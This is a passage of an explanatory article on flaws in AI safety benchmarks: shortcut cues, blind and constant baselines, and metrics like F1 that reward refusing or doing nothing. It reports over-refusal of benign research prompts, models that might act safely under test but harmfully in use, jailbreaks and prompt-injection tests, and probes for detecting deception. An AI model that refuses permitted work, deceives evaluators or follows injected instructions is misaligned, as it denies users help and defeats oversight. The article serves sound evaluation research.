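| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 84.8% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 81.8% | 49.7% | 66.5% |

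On the full set, the rule clearly beat four of the models. Its leads over Muse Spark and DeepSeek were small enough to be chance, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better. (MSSBench normally grades a model's full answer to the request, so these figures aren't comparable with its published scores.)

The 640-pixel limit wasn't chosen to fit the test cases. Barrios and Barrios split the data in half at random 200 times, found the best limit on one half, and tried it on the other. The best limit was 640 pixels in 197 of the splits, and accuracy on the other half again averaged 82.3%.

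### Removing the size cue

The cue came from how the benchmark's creators collected their pictures. They took the safe photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and searched the web for the unsafe ones, which were mostly larger. The cue could arise this way even if every picture was labeled correctly.

To build the corrected set, Barrios and Barrios kept only the pairs in which the two images' longest sides were within 20% of each other, which left 142. They also trained a simple classifier on seven properties of the image files, such as height, file size and JPEG quality, and dropped the pairs in which it clearly favoured the right answer. This left 88 pairs, or 176 cases.

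They measured what was left of the cue with the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a system gives each case $x$ a risk score $s(x)$, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{unsafe}}) > s(x_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold the system uses to separate safe from unsafe.

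The file classifier had an AUROC of 0.879 on the full set and 0.427 on the corrected set, but the second figure means little because the selection had removed the pairs it got right. When Barrios and Barrios retrained it on the corrected set alone, it reached 0.597. This estimate is rough because the set has so few pairs (95% interval 0.383 to 0.686). Still, randomly swapping the labels gave a result this extreme only about 4% of the time, so a weak cue probably remains. COCO and web photographs may also differ in style, which a large model might detect even though simple pixel classifiers could not.

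The size rule fell to 50% on the corrected set, but no model lost more than 3.2 points and Qwen3.8-Flash gained almost 6. The models therefore don't seem to have relied on size. Five of them also did no worse than usual on either safe or unsafe photographs in the 212 cases where the size rule gives the wrong answer.

But a score of about 80% on the original benchmark isn't good evidence that a model recognises dangerous scenes, because a system that recognises nothing can match it. Developers who train a model on these pictures may also teach it the size rule by accident. And the overall score doesn't show how often models miss the difference that the test is about. The same five models gave both photographs the same label in 33% to 61% of pairs.

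The test is also unrealistic because its prompt tells the model to look for danger. Most users who want camera settings don't add that instruction. Barrios and Barrios gave two small open models the requests from 150 pairs without the instruction, and three other models judged whether each answer contained any warning. Qwen3.5-2B gave a warning for 55% of the unsafe photographs and 45% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave one for about a quarter of each. Yet with the instruction, both models had rated the unsafe photograph as riskier in at least 92% of these pairs. The instruction is a kind of oracle information, since it prompts the model to use an ability it rarely uses otherwise.

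### When the request gives the answer away

The audit found no comparable leak through the image files in the other five benchmarks, but some of them could largely be solved without the image. In HoliSafe, the image and the request are each harmless alone, and the model must judge whether they are harmful together. Many of its images appear twice, once with a request that is safe in context and once with one that isn't, whereas MSSBench chat keeps the request the same and changes the image.

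Barrios and Barrios ran fourteen open models on HoliSafe with the images removed. This is an input-blind baseline, a predictor that doesn't receive the part of the input that the benchmark is supposed to test. The best model, Molmo2-O-7B, had an AUROC of 0.914 without the images and 0.874 with them. Seven of the fourteen models ranked the cases better without the images.

Unlike the size cue, a request that hints at danger is a legitimate reason to be careful, and a deployed model would see it too. But the score then measures how well a model reads requests, even if the pictures are resized, so a developer who takes it as evidence of visual judgement will be misled.

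MSSBench also has an "embodied" part, with simulated scenes and instructions for a household robot. In 230 of its 380 pairs, the wording of the instruction differs between the safe and the unsafe scene. On these pairs, twelve of the fourteen models had an AUROC between 0.657 and 0.822. On the 150 pairs with identical instructions, no model did better than 0.598. The two groups contain different scenes, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. But ten of the models ranked the cases with different wording better from the text alone than with the scene, which suggests that the wording explains much of the gap.

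Combining datasets can also create a shortcut. Barrios and Barrios merged two small benchmarks, MOSSBench and SIUO, for their own tests. All 167 SIUO items are unsafe, while MOSSBench contains both safe and unsafe items, so knowing that an item came from SIUO is enough to label it. In this case the shortcut would have lowered most models' scores, because thirteen of the fourteen rated the unsafe SIUO items as safer than the unsafe MOSSBench ones. Confounding by source can therefore raise or lower a score, so Barrios and Barrios reported results for the two sources separately.

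VSCBench had none of these problems. It uses the same request with several safe and unsafe photographs, and the best rule based on image size was right only 51.3% of the time.

### Guessing what a model was trained on

A system can also do well on privacy tests about a model's training data without looking at the model. Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text or image was in the training data. People use it to look for copyrighted books, to find out whether a model has seen a test in advance, and to check whether unlearning worked. The MUSE measure that a simple output filter couldn't pass is a membership inference test.

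The sound way to test an attack is to train a model on a random part of a dataset and ask the attacker to tell that part (the members) from the rest (the non-members). Because the split is random, an attacker who looks only at the texts and not at the model can only guess. Outsiders can rarely do this with large commercial models, because they don't have a random set of texts that the developer left out. Researchers instead collect texts that were probably in the training data and look for similar ones that weren't.

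In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built a "blind" attack for each of eight datasets made in this way. The attacks used only the texts or captions and never queried a model. All eight beat the best published result, some only narrowly.

The clearest case is WikiMIA. Its members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues wrote a rule that finds every date in a passage and calls the passage a member if the latest date is before 2023. When they allowed it to misclassify 5% of the non-members, it identified 52.3% of the members. The best published attack, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%. A classifier that counts words identified 94.7%.

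| Dataset | Non-members wrongly flagged | Members found by best published attack | Members found by blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI, image captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers from adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The lower rows show how hard it is to repair such a dataset afterwards. LAION-MI had been filtered until a classifier found the two groups hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still stood out, and Das and colleagues found some useful differences in single characters. In the last dataset, the members are papers from February 2023 and the non-members are papers from March 2023. But the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February ones to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that March, or a tag from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

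The comparison isn't entirely fair to the published attacks, because most of the blind ones learned from labeled examples of members and non-members, which a real attacker might not have. But the date rule needed no such training and still beat the published attack on WikiMIA. In any case, Das and colleagues meant their baselines to show that the groups differ in ways unrelated to the model, not to be useful as attacks. Because of those differences, a high score isn't evidence that the model has leaked anything. The published attacks may detect real leaks, but we can't tell from these datasets.

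### A blind model as a control

One way to use such imperfect data is to measure how much of the score comes from the difference between the groups. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) did this for models that make predictions from tables, such as hospital or sales records. They wanted to know whether a whole table had been in a model's training data. Their method feeds many altered versions of the table to the model, records how its predictions change, and trains a classifier on the results.

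They then repeated the procedure on a "blind" model, TabPFN-2.5, whose training data contained only artificial tables and therefore none of the tables in question. Any success the method has on this model must come from differences between the tables.

| Model under test | AUROC on that model | AUROC on the blind model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.306 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.084 |
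| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.042 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.018 |

Wahdany and colleagues count only the difference as evidence of leakage. The first model clearly leaks information about its training data, though 0.994 alone would exaggerate how much. The result for TabDPT is much less certain. Subtracting the control removes most of the moderate leakage that its score of 0.695 would suggest. With a simpler classifier, TabDPT scored 0.675 and the blind model 0.686, so there was no evidence of leakage.

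This control is stricter than the baselines of Das and colleagues in one respect, because it runs the same method with the same inputs and changes only the model. But it reveals only the differences that this method can detect through the blind model. A classifier applied directly to the tables might detect more.

### True answers that look true

Multiple-choice tests are open to a related shortcut, because the wording of the options can reveal the correct one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a widely used test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. The best model tested in the paper was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

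They meant the test mainly for written answers, but a multiple-choice version also became popular. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a system could choose well in that version without seeing the question. He relied on two tricks:

- If one option implies another, it can't be the only correct answer. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Both must be wrong.
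- The wrong options often resemble one another, so the odd one out is usually right.

On the 256 questions he analysed, random guessing would be right 22.4% of the time, and always choosing the odd one out would be right 73% of the time. A small decision tree that combined the tricks could in theory reach 79.6%, which he later called a slight overestimate. When he had a language model apply the tricks, it scored 66.6%.

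*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the benchmark's creators, points out that their original code calculated how likely a model found each answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side. The tricks became possible when other people later began to show all the options at once. The creators then released a version with only two options per question, one right and one wrong, and tried to match the two in length and format.

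They also argued that models had probably not used the tricks, because nearly every model scored higher on the new version than on the old one. If the extra wrong options had been helping, removing them should have lowered the scores. This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing is right half the time with two options and less than a quarter of the time with the old set, so a model could lose the benefit of the tricks and still score higher.

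The new version has its own shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on half of the new questions, showing it only the options. It chose correctly on 83% of the other half. This doesn't prove that it learned a shortcut, because many of the options are complete statements, such as ones about whether water can turn into wine, and a language model may be able to identify the true one without a shortcut. Chandak and colleagues also caution that a model that can use such shortcuts might not do so when it sees the question.

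Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled out that kind of knowledge. Their classifier receives six numbers about each answer and none of its meaning:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied they are

It distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Negation mattered most. According to the web page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

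This pattern is hard to avoid in a test about misconceptions, since the truthful reply to a question that assumes something false is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues accept this but think a general test of truthfulness shouldn't let the pattern reveal so many of the answers. They removed pairs until the six numbers predicted the truthful answer barely better than chance (AUROC 0.528), which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Fourteen open models kept nearly the same ranking on the smaller set (rank correlation 0.915), so the cue probably had little effect on which models scored as most truthful.

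The cue matters more when someone trains on the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the full set and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features typical of true ones. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned to classify answers by their style. After training on the smaller set it was right 45.0% of the time. Removing the pairs therefore helped, but the classifier still did slightly worse than guessing and had not learned to tell true answers from false ones.

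The same six numbers work even better on some tests of hallucination, in which a model must spot invented answers. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, they reach an AUROC of 0.973, mostly because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval.

### Choosing the longest answer about biology

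Always choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer 46% of the time on the biology part of WMDP, a proxy test for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) while testing whether removing a subject from the training data keeps a model ignorant of it. They needed to know whether correct answers came from knowledge of the subject or from skill at multiple-choice tests.

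O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed independently. They called these 405 the shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

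They then compared a model trained on ordinary data with two trained on data they had filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Since lower scores are better here, the shortcut makes a safety method look worse than it is. With the stronger filter, the model seems to score 15 points above guessing on the full test, but only about 10 points above on the remaining questions. O'Brien and colleagues also scored each answer separately, as the original TruthfulQA code did, so that the model couldn't compare the options. With this scoring, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

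The shortcut questions still test some knowledge of biology, though. Removing biology text from the training data with the stronger filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the remaining questions. The drop should have been small if a model could answer the shortcut questions purely from the length or style of the options. Some options probably state a fact that is true or false in itself, so a model that knows the subject can pick the right one without seeing the question. Removing all 405 shortcut questions therefore also discards some evidence of knowledge.

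The other 868 items may still contain cues that give away the answer. O'Brien and colleagues only prompted their three models and didn't train them on the options, so a trained classifier might find cues that they missed. Chandak and colleagues tested GoldenSwag, a common-sense test that other researchers had corrected after finding that models could answer many items from the options alone. A model trained on GoldenSwag's options still got 93% right, compared with 87% for the uncorrected test.

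A model that had merely forgotten the biology could still score 46% by picking the longest answer, well above the 31.2% that Thaker and colleagues measured after unlearning with RMU. This further suggests that RMU disrupts how the model handles the whole question, although a model that had only forgotten facts might also fail to notice the length cue.

### Harmful requests that announce themselves

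Some safety tests consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Two of the most widely used, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain unusually many words and phrases that make the bad intent obvious, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". People who want to misuse a model have good reason to avoid such language.

The requests also closely resemble one another. In AdvBench, more than 70% of the items have a similarity score above 0.9 (out of 1) with another item, and more than 11% are near-duplicates with a score above 0.99. An equally large set of school mathematics problems has far less repetition. A model that refuses one item will probably refuse its near-copies too, so the test covers fewer different dangers than it has items.

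Models refused much less often when the obvious cues were absent, so a high refusal rate on these collections may mainly show that a model reacts to alarming words. That reaction is useful because some people do ask bluntly for harmful help, but the refusal rate gives little evidence of how the model would respond to someone who words a request more carefully.

An input-blind baseline wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the cue is in the request the model is supposed to judge. To find the problem, someone has to look at how the collection was put together and compare its requests with the ones people make.

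## Which safety scores reward doing nothing or always giving the same answer?

A system that refused every request would get full marks on AdvBench and HarmBench. Such a system is a constant baseline, meaning it gives the same output for every item or does nothing. Constant baselines can also do well on tests that include both safe and unsafe items, and on tests of agents.

### Always answering "unsafe"

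*R-Judge* (Yuan, He et al., 2024) contains 569 records of AI agents at work. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. The model under test reads each record, writes an analysis of the risks, and labels the agent's actions "safe" or "unsafe". Human annotators labelled 52.7% of the records unsafe.

A model can be right or wrong in two ways. Let TP be the number of unsafe records it labels unsafe, FN the unsafe records it misses, TN the safe records it labels safe, and FP the safe records it wrongly labels unsafe. Then

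$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and specificity is the share of safe records that it leaves alone. R-Judge ranks models by F1, which combines the first two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

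Now suppose a system answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, $\pi$. This gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, the result is 0.690. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, five of the 21 models ranked below it, with scores between 0.30 and 0.57.

The score for always answering "unsafe" depends entirely on the share of records that are unsafe. It would be 0.18 if 10% were unsafe and 0.95 if 90% were. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, doesn't have this problem. Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, and always answering "safe" gives the reverse, so both score 0.5 whatever the share.

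The two metrics can rank models in opposite orders. The table uses Yuan and colleagues' results, with balanced accuracy calculated from their recall and specificity figures.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
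| Mistral-7B (v0.2) | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Llama-2-13b has twice the F1 of Mistral-7B, but its balanced accuracy is worse than chance. It gets a respectable F1 because it labels most records unsafe, whether they are or not. Mistral-7B is slightly better than chance at telling safe records from unsafe ones, but it labels few records unsafe, and the unsafe ones it misses greatly lower its F1.

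Yuan and colleagues used a coin flip as a trivial baseline, and four of their 11 models beat it. Only GPT-4o beat always giving the same answer, so a benchmark's reported baseline can be too easy to beat.

The mix of records is also unrealistic. Yuan and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe records to make the test fair, but they note that visible risks are rare in current use. If one record in 100 were unsafe and GPT-4o kept the recall and specificity in the table, it would raise about 56 false alarms for every correct one, which would make it nearly useless as a monitor.

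### Agents that fail to do harm

R-Judge tests a model as a judge of other agents. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) instead tests models as agents by giving them harmful tasks and simulated tools. Its 110 basic tasks cover 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. In one, the agent must find someone who makes fake passports and email them an order. The harm score is the average share of the grading criteria the agent meets, such as contacting the right address, so an agent can get partial credit. A separate measure records whether it refused.

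Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on safety by subtracting each model's harm score from 1. An agent that does nothing meets none of the harm criteria, so it gets a perfect 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest of the 18 at 0.89. GPT-4o scored 0.47 and Mistral-Large 0.24.

A model can have a low harm score because it refuses or because it tries and fails. If $r$ is the share of tasks it refuses and $c$ is its average score on the rest, then roughly

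$$\text{harm score} \approx (1-r) \times c$$

Andriushchenko and colleagues report both parts. They also wrote a harmless version of each task, such as emailing a consulate to report a lost passport. A model's score on these versions shows how well it can do this kind of work when it has no reason to refuse.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score when it didn't refuse | Overall harm score | Score on harmless versions |
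|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.9% | 40.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 29.3% | 7.4% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 91.0% | 13.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 90.1% | 48.4% | 89.9% |

Gemini 1.0 Pro refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its harm score was about half as high because it was bad at the tasks. A developer who ranked the two by harm score alone would pick Gemini, even though it agreed to more of the harmful requests.

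Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly everything in these tests, so inability alone doesn't explain its lead. But inability would still raise its score if it stopped refusing. If both models had attempted the tasks they refused and done as well on them as on the others, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score would still be about 0.59, and GPT-4o's would be about 0.10. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's failures may have had little to do with harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.1 models often struggled to write tool calls in the required format, and they added a special prompt to help.

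The difference matters more under attack. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell to 33.3%, but its harm score rose only to 27.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7%, and its harm score rose to 68.7%. Some of Llama's apparent robustness would disappear if someone trained it to use tools better.

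The harm score makes good sense for its original purpose, which was mainly to measure attacks. A jailbreak that leaves a model too confused to finish a task is less dangerous than one that doesn't, and a refusal rate would miss this. The problem comes from turning the score around and treating it as a measure of how safe a model is. Wang and colleagues found that it does partly reflect refusals, since its rank correlation with a separately judged refusal rate was 0.69. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.)

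The same audit gives another example of how failed outputs can be counted as safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. Llama-3.1-8B produced a valid output on only 116 of the 300 items, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting every invalid output as safe would raise its score to 74%, slightly above the 71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced valid outputs on all but three items. Wang and colleagues therefore used only valid outputs for their main score. This avoids rewarding broken outputs, but it compares models on different sets of items.

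### An agent that returns at once

An agent that does nothing can also appear competent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer service test rather than a safety benchmark, but it includes tasks where the agent should hold back. A language model plays the customer while the agent uses a company's tools and follows its rules. *τ-bench* grades the agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state.

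Some requests are impossible under the rules. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, describes a customer who wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds it is non-refundable, and declines. The correct final state is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns immediately without reading the request also passes.

According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, such tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. This is why the do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline part, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader only searches the agent's reply for some text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes those as well. Similarly, the language model judge in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites,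 accepts an empty reply on tasks where the right answer is that the task can't be done.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, all using the same agent software. At least seven scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing, including GPT-5 with 30%, o3 with 20% and DeepSeek R1 with 10%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%.

The impossible tasks are still useful because they can show whether an agent changes a booking that it should have left alone, which an airline would want to know. DeepSeek R1 passed five tasks in total, so if the same 38% were impossible, it failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes. Some of these runs may have crashed, but in others it presumably made this mistake.

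One overall score mixes two abilities, so very different agents can get the same result. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 tasks (54%), which could mean that it passed all 19 impossible tasks but completed only eight of the 31 others, or that it failed all 19 and completed 27 of the 31.

### Counting needless refusals

Tests that reward refusal can penalize excessive refusal by including harmless requests and counting how often a model refuses them. XSTest, for example, contains both dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. A system that refuses everything gets full marks on the dangerous prompts and none on the harmless ones.

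When Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, every model refused between 83% and 100% of the dangerous prompts, but the models differed much more on the harmless ones. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these and o3-mini refused 30%, while the others refused 15% or less. Claude 3 Haiku had come second on AgentHarm, with a safety score of 0.81, and o3-mini had come fourth.

Over-refusal doesn't seem to explain the AgentHarm ranking in general, though these two cases might suggest it does. Across 17 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and needless refusals was close to zero (−0.01), although a sample this small doesn't rule out a connection. In AgentHarm's own tests, models almost never refused the harmless versions of the tasks, but Andriushchenko and colleagues had worded those versions to avoid refusals, so they are an easier check than XSTest.

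Refusal rates vary even more among newer models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same biology research prompts to a range of models, which refused anywhere from under 1% of them (DeepSeek V3.2, among others) to about 95% (Kimi K2.6). Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, whereas a model that refuses according to risk should refuse more of the borderline ones. On a test made up only of dangerous biology prompts, Kimi K2.6 would probably look like the safest model, even though it refuses nearly every prompt, including benign ones.

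A developer can also change the refusal rate with little effort. Andriushchenko and colleagues cut GPT-4o's harm score from 48.4% to 16.6% by adding a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity. They tested only harmful tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction also made the model refuse harmless ones.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 agent safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that they often score safety without checking whether the agent is still useful. They also ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This disagreement makes any single score a poor summary of how safe an agent is, though some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks test different risks.

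### When ability raises the score

AgentHarm can make a weak model look safe because the model can't complete the tasks. On other safety benchmarks, greater capability alone raises a model's score.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this in three steps:

1. They gave dozens of models a set of ordinary ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the standardised scores in a table $B$ with one row per model.
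2. They found the single weighting of the tests, $PC_1$, along which the models differed most. Each model's ability score is its row of $B$ multiplied by these weights. For chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the table.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the ability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that higher meant safer.

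| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. A company could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

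A score that correlates highly with capability gives little evidence that anyone has done anything about safety beyond making the model more capable. The score can still be accurate, since a more capable model that repeats fewer falsehoods is more truthful, and its users benefit. The last two rows also show that more capable models can behave worse.

Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with ability doesn't prove a benchmark is good either. One part of BBQ, a test of social bias, consists of ambiguous questions, where the right answer is always that there isn't enough information. Its correlation with ability was −0.37, but a system could get full marks by giving that one answer every time. The other part adds the missing information, so the model has to work out the answer, and its correlation was 0.77. Ren and colleagues criticise developers, including Google DeepMind, for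 reporting the second part as a safety result, since BBQ's creators meant it for comparison. But the second part can be used to detect a system that always gives the same answer, so the two parts are much more informative together.

A benchmark's metric can matter as much as its questions. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' results on R-Judge with the same models' scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

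| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A system that always answers "safe" has a specificity of 1, so specificity is not a purer measure of safety just because it hardly correlates with knowledge. Recall and specificity each depend heavily on how readily a model raises an alarm, which may have little to do with what it knows. Averaging the two into balanced accuracy largely cancels out that tendency and leaves the skill of telling safe from unsafe, which more knowledgeable models tend to have. The correlation of balanced accuracy with ability may therefore be a sign that it measures the right skill.

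These correlations can also change a lot as models are added. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but 0.16 with 20 models.

### Does the constant answer matter in practice?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't discover the weakness in F1, which Lipton and colleagues described in 2014. A defender of R-Judge could argue that nobody would deploy a monitor that flags every run, and that a metric favouring recall is reasonable because missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

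R-Judge has a second measure, in which GPT-4 compares each model's written analysis of the unsafe records with the annotators' description of the risk. A system that always gives the same answer without reasons scores 0. But because the measure leaves out the safe records, it doesn't penalise a model that finds risks everywhere. Among the records involving attacks, Llama-2-7b flagged 91.5% of the unsafe ones and 92.5% of the safe ones. Its analyses still scored 86.75 out of 100, second only to GPT-4o's.

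Real models can give almost the same answer every time. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B labelled nearly every record unsafe. Its specificity was 0.04 and its balanced accuracy was 0.52, so its recall must have been about $2 \times 0.52 - 0.04 = 1.00$, which gives an F1 of about 0.70. The F1 of o3-mini was also 0.70, but its specificity was 0.97 and its recall about 0.55. A developer who saw only the F1 scores would think the two were equally good monitors, although Llama-3.1-8B flags almost every harmless record and o3-mini misses nearly half of the dangerous ones.

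The objection doesn't apply to high scores. Suppose a judge with no skill flags a random share $q$ of the records. Its recall is about $q$ and its precision about $\pi$, so

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2\pi q}{\pi + q}$$

Random flagging gets its highest F1 when it flags every record ($q = 1$), so on R-Judge it should not score much more than 0.690. DeepSeek-V3's recall and specificity imply an F1 of roughly 0.85, which requires telling many of the safe and unsafe records apart.

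## Do methods that read a model's internals beat simpler tests?

The safety scores in the last section depend on what a model outputs. If a model can tell a test from real use, it may refuse harmful requests in the test and carry them out later. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues argue in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) that watching outputs isn't enough, because a model might produce harmless answers while its internal reasoning is misaligned. Safety researchers therefore hope to find signs of deception or hidden aims inside the model.

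As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on activations $h$ with labelled examples. It learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and estimates the probability that a text has some property:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

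A sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. An autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only what someone has already labelled.

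### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If autoencoder features match the concepts a model uses, they should help a classifier, especially when labels are few or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of its results are for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model.

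The ordinary methods, including a linear probe, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, used the activations at the last token of each text. The autoencoder method trained a linear probe on only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data separate from the test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with the autoencoder probes included. If autoencoders help, choosing from the larger set should give better test results.

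With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class much rarer than the other.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the test texts, for example by translating them.

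The autoencoder probes gave no average advantage under any of these conditions. One task, detecting the phrase "living room", suggests why they did badly on changed texts. A feature labelled as representing mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

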